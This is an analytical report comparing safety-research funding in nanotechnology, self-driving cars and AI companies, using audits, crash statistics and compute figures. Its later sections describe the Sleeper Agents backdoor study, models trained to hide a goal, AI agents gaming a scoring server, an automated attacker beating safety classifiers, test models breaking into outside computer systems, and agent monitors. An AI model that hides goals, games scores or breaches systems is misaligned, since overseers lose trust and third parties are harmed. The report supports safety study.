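| Whole project goes to its main purpose | $0 | 2% |
| Cost is divided | $400,000 | 6% |
| Safety agency counts everything | $1 million | At least 12% |

If a law required a 5 percent share, this agency would be $3 million short under the NIH's rule but would comply easily under the other two, even though the research would be the same. The NIH's rule can also exaggerate small changes. If the safety part of one project grew from $400,000 to $510,000, safety would become its main purpose, and the reported total would rise by $1 million.

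A set-aside therefore secures relevant research only if someone outside the agency checks the projects against a fixed definition. The auditors did this twice for nanotechnology. In 2010 they questioned the relevance of 43 of 236 projects, or 18 percent, the same proportion as in 2006. The White House science office had generally agreed with their first findings, but by early 2012 the agencies still had no new written guidance.

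The proportion of doubtful projects hardly changed, so the reported growth is more trustworthy than the reported amounts. Agencies did expand safety research, although from a lower level than they claimed. Its funding rose from $30.5 million in 2006 to roughly $64 million in 2010, counting only projects that the auditors accepted and leaving out the newly added agencies and the stimulus money.

### What the money studied, and when

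Early safety research was poorly matched to the products on sale. Maynard compared six kinds of material and found that carbon received about 80 percent of the research money, although only 34 percent of the consumer products in his comparison contained it. Silver, which kills bacteria, was in 30 percent. There were 24 projects on the lungs and none specifically on the digestive system, even though companies were already selling foods and supplements that they said contained nanomaterials. He wondered whether there were more projects on the lungs because they were the greatest concern or because lung specialists were more active in the field.

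By 2010, agencies had corrected part of this. Of the 193 projects that the auditors accepted, 70 studied carbon nanotubes, 60 silver and 48 titanium dioxide. The results differed by material, so no single verdict on nanotechnology was possible. Carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of rats. Silver particles were toxic to aquatic life, and particles washed out of clothing might disrupt the bacteria that treat sewage. Titanium dioxide in sunscreen was unlikely to get far into the skin, but in 2011 the occupational safety institute judged that inhaling the nanoscale form might cause cancer. It recommended an exposure limit for workers that was one-eighth of its limit for larger particles.

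These findings came after wide use had begun. In 2006, manufacturers already claimed to use nanotechnology in about 300 consumer products, while highly relevant research was still only about 1 percent of the budget. A genome-style set-aside of 5 percent would have provided about $250 million by the end of that year. If a third of it had gone to highly relevant research, as in the reported spending for 2006, such research would still have received about $85 million, most of it before Maynard's review. But the money might not have bought that much good research, since the field had few specialists and lacked basic methods for measuring exposure.

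In a 2009 review of the federal strategy, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that it had no clear goals or plan for reaching them, and that many of the listed projects were mainly about basic science or new applications. The council published its own strategy in 2012. By then, agencies were spending more than $100 million a year, but the council found little progress on some important questions, including what happens when people swallow nanomaterials, a gap Maynard had noticed in 2006. It recommended keeping spending steady for about five years, with modest additions for shared data and measurement tools. It also recommended separate managers, with separate budgets, for promoting nanotechnology and for studying its risks. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar change in 1973, when it took safety research away from the head of reactor development.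 In a 2013 follow-up report, after little more than a year, the council found uneven progress.

In 2012 GAO asked for performance targets and an estimate of what the necessary safety research would cost. In June 2016 an official of the nanotechnology program told GAO that no cost estimate existed, so nobody could say whether 5 percent was enough.

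## Self-driving cars and private capital

Private investors paid for most of the work on self-driving cars, and nobody set aside a fixed share of the money for research on the risks. Several companies raced to sell driverless rides, and regulators wrote many of their rules after the cars were on public roads. These conditions make the industry the closest historical match to today's AI companies.

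Safety research is harder to separate from capability research in self-driving cars than in a reactor program, because a car that recognizes pedestrians more reliably is both safer and closer to being a product. None of the three companies compared below published the share of its spending that went to safety, but their records show how they handled precautions that had no commercial use and what they learned from their crashes.

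### How much money came

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, according to documents from a later lawsuit. Other companies then hurried to catch up. In 2016, Uber began testing its own cars and General Motors (GM) bought the startup Cruise. Ford committed $1 billion to another startup, Argo AI, in 2017.

Estimates of how much private money went into self-driving cars depend on what is included. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found about $80 billion of investments and deals between August 2014 and June 2017, including Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, an established maker of driver-assistance technology. The Information, a technology news site, counted only development spending by about 30 companies through the end of 2019, which came to $16 billion.

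Google's project became Waymo, which Google's parent, Alphabet, still controls. Waymo first took outside money in 2020 and raised its largest sums after its rivals had failed. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* (2026) puts Waymo's value at $45 billion in October 2024, when Alphabet committed $5 billion over several years. In February 2026, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion round at a valuation of $126 billion. Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief executives as saying the money would bring "unprecedented velocity, while maintaining our industry-leading safety standards." That October, Waymo borrowed another $5 billion, its first debt, according to Browning's *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (2026).

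### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had not applied for a $150 testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state required very little.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks.

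The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second. Engineers had added this delay because false alarms made the cars brake hard. They had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, and Uber had no adequate means of countering this. In the fall of 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also faulted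 Arizona for insufficient oversight.

Uber spent $457 million on self-driving cars and related projects in 2018, so it could easily have paid for a safety manager, but it was short of time. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's team was preparing a demonstration for the new chief executive and hoped to start a driverless service by the end of the year. Its cars were struggling to average 13 miles before a human had to intervene, while Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

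Uber stopped testing for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and introduced a formal safety management system. Uber had received funding earlier but made these changes only after the crash. Investors led by Toyota put another $1 billion into the self-driving unit in 2019, but in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, along with $400 million.

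### Cruise in San Francisco

By October 2, 2023, Cruise had removed the human operators from its cars. That day, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and made the car pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after minor crashes. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. She survived with severe injuries.

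The next day, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

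California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

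GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion over eight years. It cited the time and money still needed and the growing competition. The crash probably contributed, since it had kept Cruise out of commercial service for a year while Waymo expanded. But Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI in 2022 without any comparable crash, so GM might have stopped anyway.

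### Why proof of safety takes so many miles

Private capital paid for research tools that a small team could not have afforded, such as large-scale simulators. Engineers can use a simulator to replay a difficult encounter thousands of times, varying a pedestrian's speed or the moment another driver brakes. By 2020 Waymo's software had driven about 15 billion simulated miles, 750 times as many as its cars had driven on public roads.

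In 2021, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

This method tests software against mistakes that people make. A library of human crashes would not have included a car that pulls over with somebody underneath because its software misjudged the type of collision. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes estimating a system's accident rate from 118 carefully chosen cases instead of billions of miles of driving. This second approach has the same weakness, because people can only choose cases they have imagined.

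Real driving can reveal such failures, but serious crashes are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would on average have three fatal crashes in 250 million miles, and the chance of having none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A company therefore needs about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. If one fatal crash happens, it needs about 395 million.

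Even very safe cars will have some crashes, so the last column of the table assumes that driverless cars crash half as often as human drivers. It gives the miles a company's cars must drive to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer by any amount.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crashes | Miles needed at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
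| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 93 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 1.6 billion |

The first two rates are Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in its cities, and the third is the national figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year. They would need about three months for the injury comparison, four years for serious injuries and 74 years for deaths. If engineers changed the software during that time, the miles driven before the change would be only partial evidence about the new version.

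A company can discover that its cars are dangerous in far fewer miles. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when one killed Herzberg. Human drivers would have had about a 4 percent chance of any fatal crash over that distance. Cruise's record was less clear. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, mostly in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for the city implies that human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so one such crash could not show that Cruise's cars were worse than people. The evidence against Cruise came from what the car did after the impact and what the company told regulators.

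### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has enough miles for the first two comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo staff did most of the work. The researchers built the human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes.

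The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but the 95 percent confidence interval was wide (39 to 99 percent) because there were so few such crashes. They had 96 percent fewer intersection crashes with any injury, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The counts below follow from its percentages and differences.

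| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The last reduction is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. The extra miles have therefore removed most of the doubt about whether these cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers on surface streets, but they are still far too few to measure a moderate reduction in deaths.

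The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had.

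The IIHS figure of 81 percent fewer injury crashes is close to Waymo's own. But the overall reduction varied between cities, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers.

Insurance claims are another check, because the people who suffered the damage make them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than among drivers generally. Waymo worked on that study too, with the insurer Swiss Re.

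One reason for caution is that about half of driverless cars in crashes have no passengers to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a fairly severe crash injures someone. The lack of passengers cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes or injures fewer pedestrians. Jang also finds that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars are hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that abrupt braking led to these crashes.

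Most of this evidence came after wide use had begun. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and the study with a clear result on serious injuries appeared five years later. The company could not have collected those miles without deploying the cars, but it limited the danger by starting in one place and expanding slowly.

### Why similar money gave different results

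Waymo's owner, Alphabet, had enough money to wait for results. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of the February round, which made Waymo less dependent on investors who wanted quick results. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron reports that the company had been aiming for freeways since 2009. California allowed Waymo to use freeways in March 2024, and the company waited another 20 months before offering freeway rides to the public.

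The new loan may make it more expensive for Waymo to delay expansion. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a report that the loan's interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which adds about $260 million a year to Waymo's costs whether or not it expands.

GM was patient too, judging by how long it paid for Cruise, but it had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Uber was trying to catch a rival with a seven-year head start. The laboratory race produced weak evidence that people take more risks when they are behind, but Uber's behavior fits that pattern. With only three companies, we can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of Waymo's earlier start, better technology or luck.

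Reporting rules also changed between the two crashes. Arizona did not require Uber to report on its testing, but by 2023 federal regulators required companies to report crashes of automated cars. That requirement allowed prosecutors to bring a case against Cruise when it left the dragging out of its report. Companies still don't have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so regulators cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates. Regulators also have no equivalent of aviation's confidential reports of near misses.

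Liability had less effect than the loss of a permit. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. Suspending Cruise's permits stopped its business. Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in state and federal penalties and reportedly settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million, but it lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so even the settlement was less than two days' losses.

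In 2026 Waymo had ample money and a good crash record, but still had trouble on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. In August Waymo expanded its overall service area in California.

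On November 5, three more Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market.

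No one could have predicted this from Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, because it leaves out freeways and counts crashes, and the incidents on November 5 caused no collisions or injuries. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before," according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Arizona had suspended Uber's testing only after Herzberg's death.

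## AI companies: what their money has bought in safety research

AI developers, like self-driving car companies, mostly raise money without promising a fixed share of it to safety. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Its research budget has grown so quickly that even this small share is probably more money than it spent on safety research a year earlier.

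### Investors' money and customers' money

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. The table shows what it earned and spent in two half-years. The figures come from its October prospectus, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
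|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, revenue covered about a third of Anthropic's operating costs, and investors covered the rest. A year later, revenue covered about 96 percent. By then, customers were paying for nearly all of the company's research, including its safety research, although investors had paid for much of the work behind the products those customers were buying.

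The newer capital matters more for what Anthropic can promise to buy. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, "regardless of actual usage." Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware. If two-thirds of that went to R&D and 6 percent of the R&D compute went to safety, safety researchers would have about $4 billion of compute a year and all other R&D about $65 billion.

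The prospectus gives less detail about how Anthropic divides its research budget. Tom's Hardware sorts the company's costs into serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

OpenAI's finances are harder to examine because its filing for a share sale is still confidential. It announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025, and a $122 billion round a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for R&D. None of these figures shows how much went to safety.

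### Six percent of research compute

Anthropic published its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026. The estimate covers only July 13 to 20, which may be unrepresentative because a large training run would lower the safety share and a gap between runs would raise it.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news accounts differ on what it measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, gives a similar but less precise account, in which safety received 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research. EconoTimes'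 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all R&D compute.

The first reading is more likely. Three of the four accounts support it, and Business Today adds that Anthropic called both figures conservative estimates, which makes most sense if both are safety shares. That reading would also mean that safety research is more automated than other research. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 research chips did AI-driven work, 12 percent of those, or 24 chips, would work on safety, out of 60 safety chips in total. AI would then drive 40 percent of safety compute but only 20 percent of all research compute.

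Safety's share of compute may understate the effort companies put into it. Business Today reports Anthropic saying that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. For example, if a typical safety researcher used a quarter as much compute as a colleague elsewhere in R&D (an invented ratio), safety would use about 6 percent of compute even with 20 percent of researchers working on it.

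### How spending can rise while the share falls

Anthropic has given no comparable share for 2025, so we can't tell whether the growth in its budget raised or lowered the share. It could, for example, have fallen from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 6 percent a year later.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $1,200 million | $5,930 million | 4.9 times |
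| Safety share | 12% | 6% | Half |
| Safety research | $144 million | $356 million | 2.5 times |
| Other research | $1,056 million | $5,574 million | 5.3 times |

Anthropic's growth probably bought more safety research, despite safety's lower share. If 6 percent is right for 2026, safety's compute budget has grown unless its share in 2025 was above 30 percent, which seems unlikely. The amounts are rough because the research estimates include some internal use of Claude that is not research, and the 6 percent comes from a week just after the half-year.

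Even if safety research speeds up, it may not keep pace with other research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. If we apply it to the example and hold labor constant, the extra compute makes safety research about 1.5 times as fast and other research about 2.1 times as fast. If a safety problem was three years from being solved and a dangerous capability was also three years away, the developer would now solve the problem after about 24 months and reach the capability after about 17. The solution would come a year sooner than without the extra compute, but about seven months after the dangerous capability.

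Greenblatt's formula describes progress in AI software, and safety research may respond differently to compute. The example also keeps the price of compute the same in both years. Cheaper chips would speed up both kinds of research without changing the order of arrival.

Tadepalli mainly reinterprets METR's estimate that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's speed of development. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, money contributed more to the acceleration than METR's figure suggests, because compute is Anthropic's largest expense.

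Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details could help other developers go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about.

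### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then.

The last condition limited the promise to a fifth of a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's total grew. If the total increased tenfold, the team would be entitled to 2 percent of it.

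The team apparently did not get even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He left after a dispute with the company's leaders, and Fortune's sources were anonymous, but both described a shortage of compute.

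OpenAI was well funded at the time, as Microsoft had agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in January 2023. The money also made chips more valuable for other purposes, because OpenAI had a popular product to run and stronger models to train. Nobody outside OpenAI could check or enforce its 20 percent pledge, whereas Congress had written the genome program's 5 percent minimum into law.

The team still produced useful research in its ten months. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), studied whether a strong AI model could outperform the weaker model that trained it. Anthropic later used the same kind of experiment to test whether AI systems could do alignment research themselves.

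### Minimum shares, caps and audits

Some researchers want a much larger minimum than the genome program's. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety. One-third of Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 would be nearly $2 billion, more than five times the $356 million in the example.

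AI companies can move compute to safety work much faster than biodefense agencies could train microbiologists, because a manager can reassign a chip in a day. But somebody has to design useful experiments to run, so a sudden jump to one-third might produce many weak ones. A gradual increase would waste less compute, but it might come too late if capabilities are improving as fast as METR found.

A minimum share for safety also leaves the company free to spend more on capability research in absolute terms, as long as safety grows with it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research directly, and give the example of a hypothetical company that cuts it from 64 to 19 percent of its compute.

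| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which would reduce the financial loss. But the change also raises non-capability research from about 6 to 37 percent of all research compute, slightly more than the one-third minimum that Bengio and his colleagues asked for. A company that met this minimum by expanding its safety research would not slow its capability research.

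Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," a period of very rapid improvement driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent disaster and want governments to use it to set up stricter controls. The benefit is temporary partly because the cap is a percentage. A company that cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute would be using as much compute for it as before once its total compute grew 4.3-fold. Anthropic's spending on compute grew 3.8-fold in one year.

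IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional shift of resources to a permanent share. Policymakers would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed such a threshold, they would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless but, unlike a fixed cap, it works only if someone recognizes in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

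All of these rules require knowing what the chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes, as a first step, that companies report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean describe the procedure. The company logs every job, converts hours on different chips to a common unit, and sorts the jobs into categories with the help of AI and human reviewers. The auditors must confirm that the jobs match their labels and that the company has disclosed all its chips. Without the second check, a company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the rest.

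Lifland also argues that a cap has to cover small experiments as well as large training runs. Otherwise, researchers could keep improving their algorithms in small experiments, and the company would use all the improvements at once in its next large run.

Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability work as safety work. Nanotechnology agencies did something similar, perhaps innocently, when they counted projects on water filters as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful work as capability research, because they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't. Under such a rule, interpretability research that also helped engineers improve a model would count against the cap on capability research. This would discourage some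 useful safety work, but companies would gain less from mislabeling. If the same rule were applied to a minimum safety share, it might show that a company reporting 6 percent was below the minimum.

Anthropic agrees that compute is worth measuring, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company has also said it will let independent evaluators inside the company verify measurements like these, but until they do, the 6 percent figure is its own count.

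### Does safety research need a rich developer?

Anthropic's founders have long argued that leading on safety takes building advanced models as well as theory. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023. Evan Hubinger's team was training a version of Claude to appear to pursue one goal while secretly pursuing another, which was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception.

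In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Researchers who had studied only small models might have concluded that the problem was easier than it is.

This is good evidence that some safety research needs strong models, but weaker evidence that safety researchers need to work for the company that builds them, because an outside team could have run the experiment with enough access to the model's training. If the model would not otherwise have existed, building it to study its dangers also brings those dangers closer. The case for building strong models to study them is therefore strongest for a developer whose rivals would soon build an equally capable one.

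A newer argument is that developers can use their models to do safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI's superalignment team had studied in 2023. In this problem, a weaker model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80 percent correctly if it were trained on correct answers. The gap is 20 points, so a method that lets the teacher train the strong model to 70 percent recovers half of it.

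Each copy of Claude had an isolated workspace, code storage, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its methods. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* adds that Anthropic gave each copy a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to each training example. The copies then proposed and tested ideas without further direction.

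After five days, the AI agents had recovered 97 percent of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in a week. In the example, those results would be scores of 79.4 and 64.6 percent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, which is about $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked eight hours a day for seven days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. So the experiment does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, but agents are cheap, and a company can run many at once.

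Anthropic reported that the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new math problems but only 47 percent on coding. When researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's ordinary training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the real problem, such as making the strong model choose the most common answer instead of learning from its teacher.

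The problem also suited automation because a server could score ideas quickly and objectively. Many alignment problems can't be scored this way. Nobody can yet reliably grade whether an AI system would behave well in a situation it has never encountered, so agents working on that problem would have less to guide them and could more easily mislead people by accident.

Rich developers had less of an advantage in the April experiment than it first appears. The experiment cost about one twenty-thousandth of the $356 million in the earlier example, and Anthropic was already selling access to Claude Opus 4.6, so a university team could have paid for similar work. Creating the model took billions of dollars, but that money did not have to come from a safety budget.

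A later project did depend on inside access. Anthropic uses AI filters called classifiers to block dangerous requests, and it had offered outsiders rewards for finding ways around them. It then built an automated attacker and tested it on the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filters. In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that the attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest took weeks to months. This security research is immediately useful because engineers can repeat the test whenever they change a filter. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success, and it had not yet published the full method.

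Automation could therefore greatly increase how much funding safety research can use productively, but it does the same for capability research. Business Today reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversaw the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to design their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

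If automation makes every kind of research five times as fast, it gives safety no relative advantage. Safety gains an advantage only if more of its work is easy to automate, or if developers assign it more of the automated researchers. The likely reading of the 12 percent figure suggests that AI-driven work used about twice as large a share of Anthropic's safety compute as of its research compute overall. But AI may do best on safety problems where results can be clearly scored, which would leave people with the problems they have found hardest to solve.

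### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded the following month. For two weeks, the company paused one form of training on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also introduced a monitoring system that increased the compute needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent, and said it would not charge customers for the extra compute.

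Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by the end of August it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work.

Monitoring is a precaution, like guards at a nuclear plant, and most of the resources it uses do not go to research. Counting it as research could make a safety budget look much larger. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety research, and another 20 to monitor all of this work. If it counts the monitoring as safety research, its reported safety share rises from 6 percent to about 22 percent. It would appear to exceed OpenAI's 2023 promise even though it had done no additional safety research.

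Monitoring puts earlier research to use. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, and Business Today reports that a monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. That month, the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterward and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. These figures show that the company acted on its monitors' warnings, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the monitors missed.

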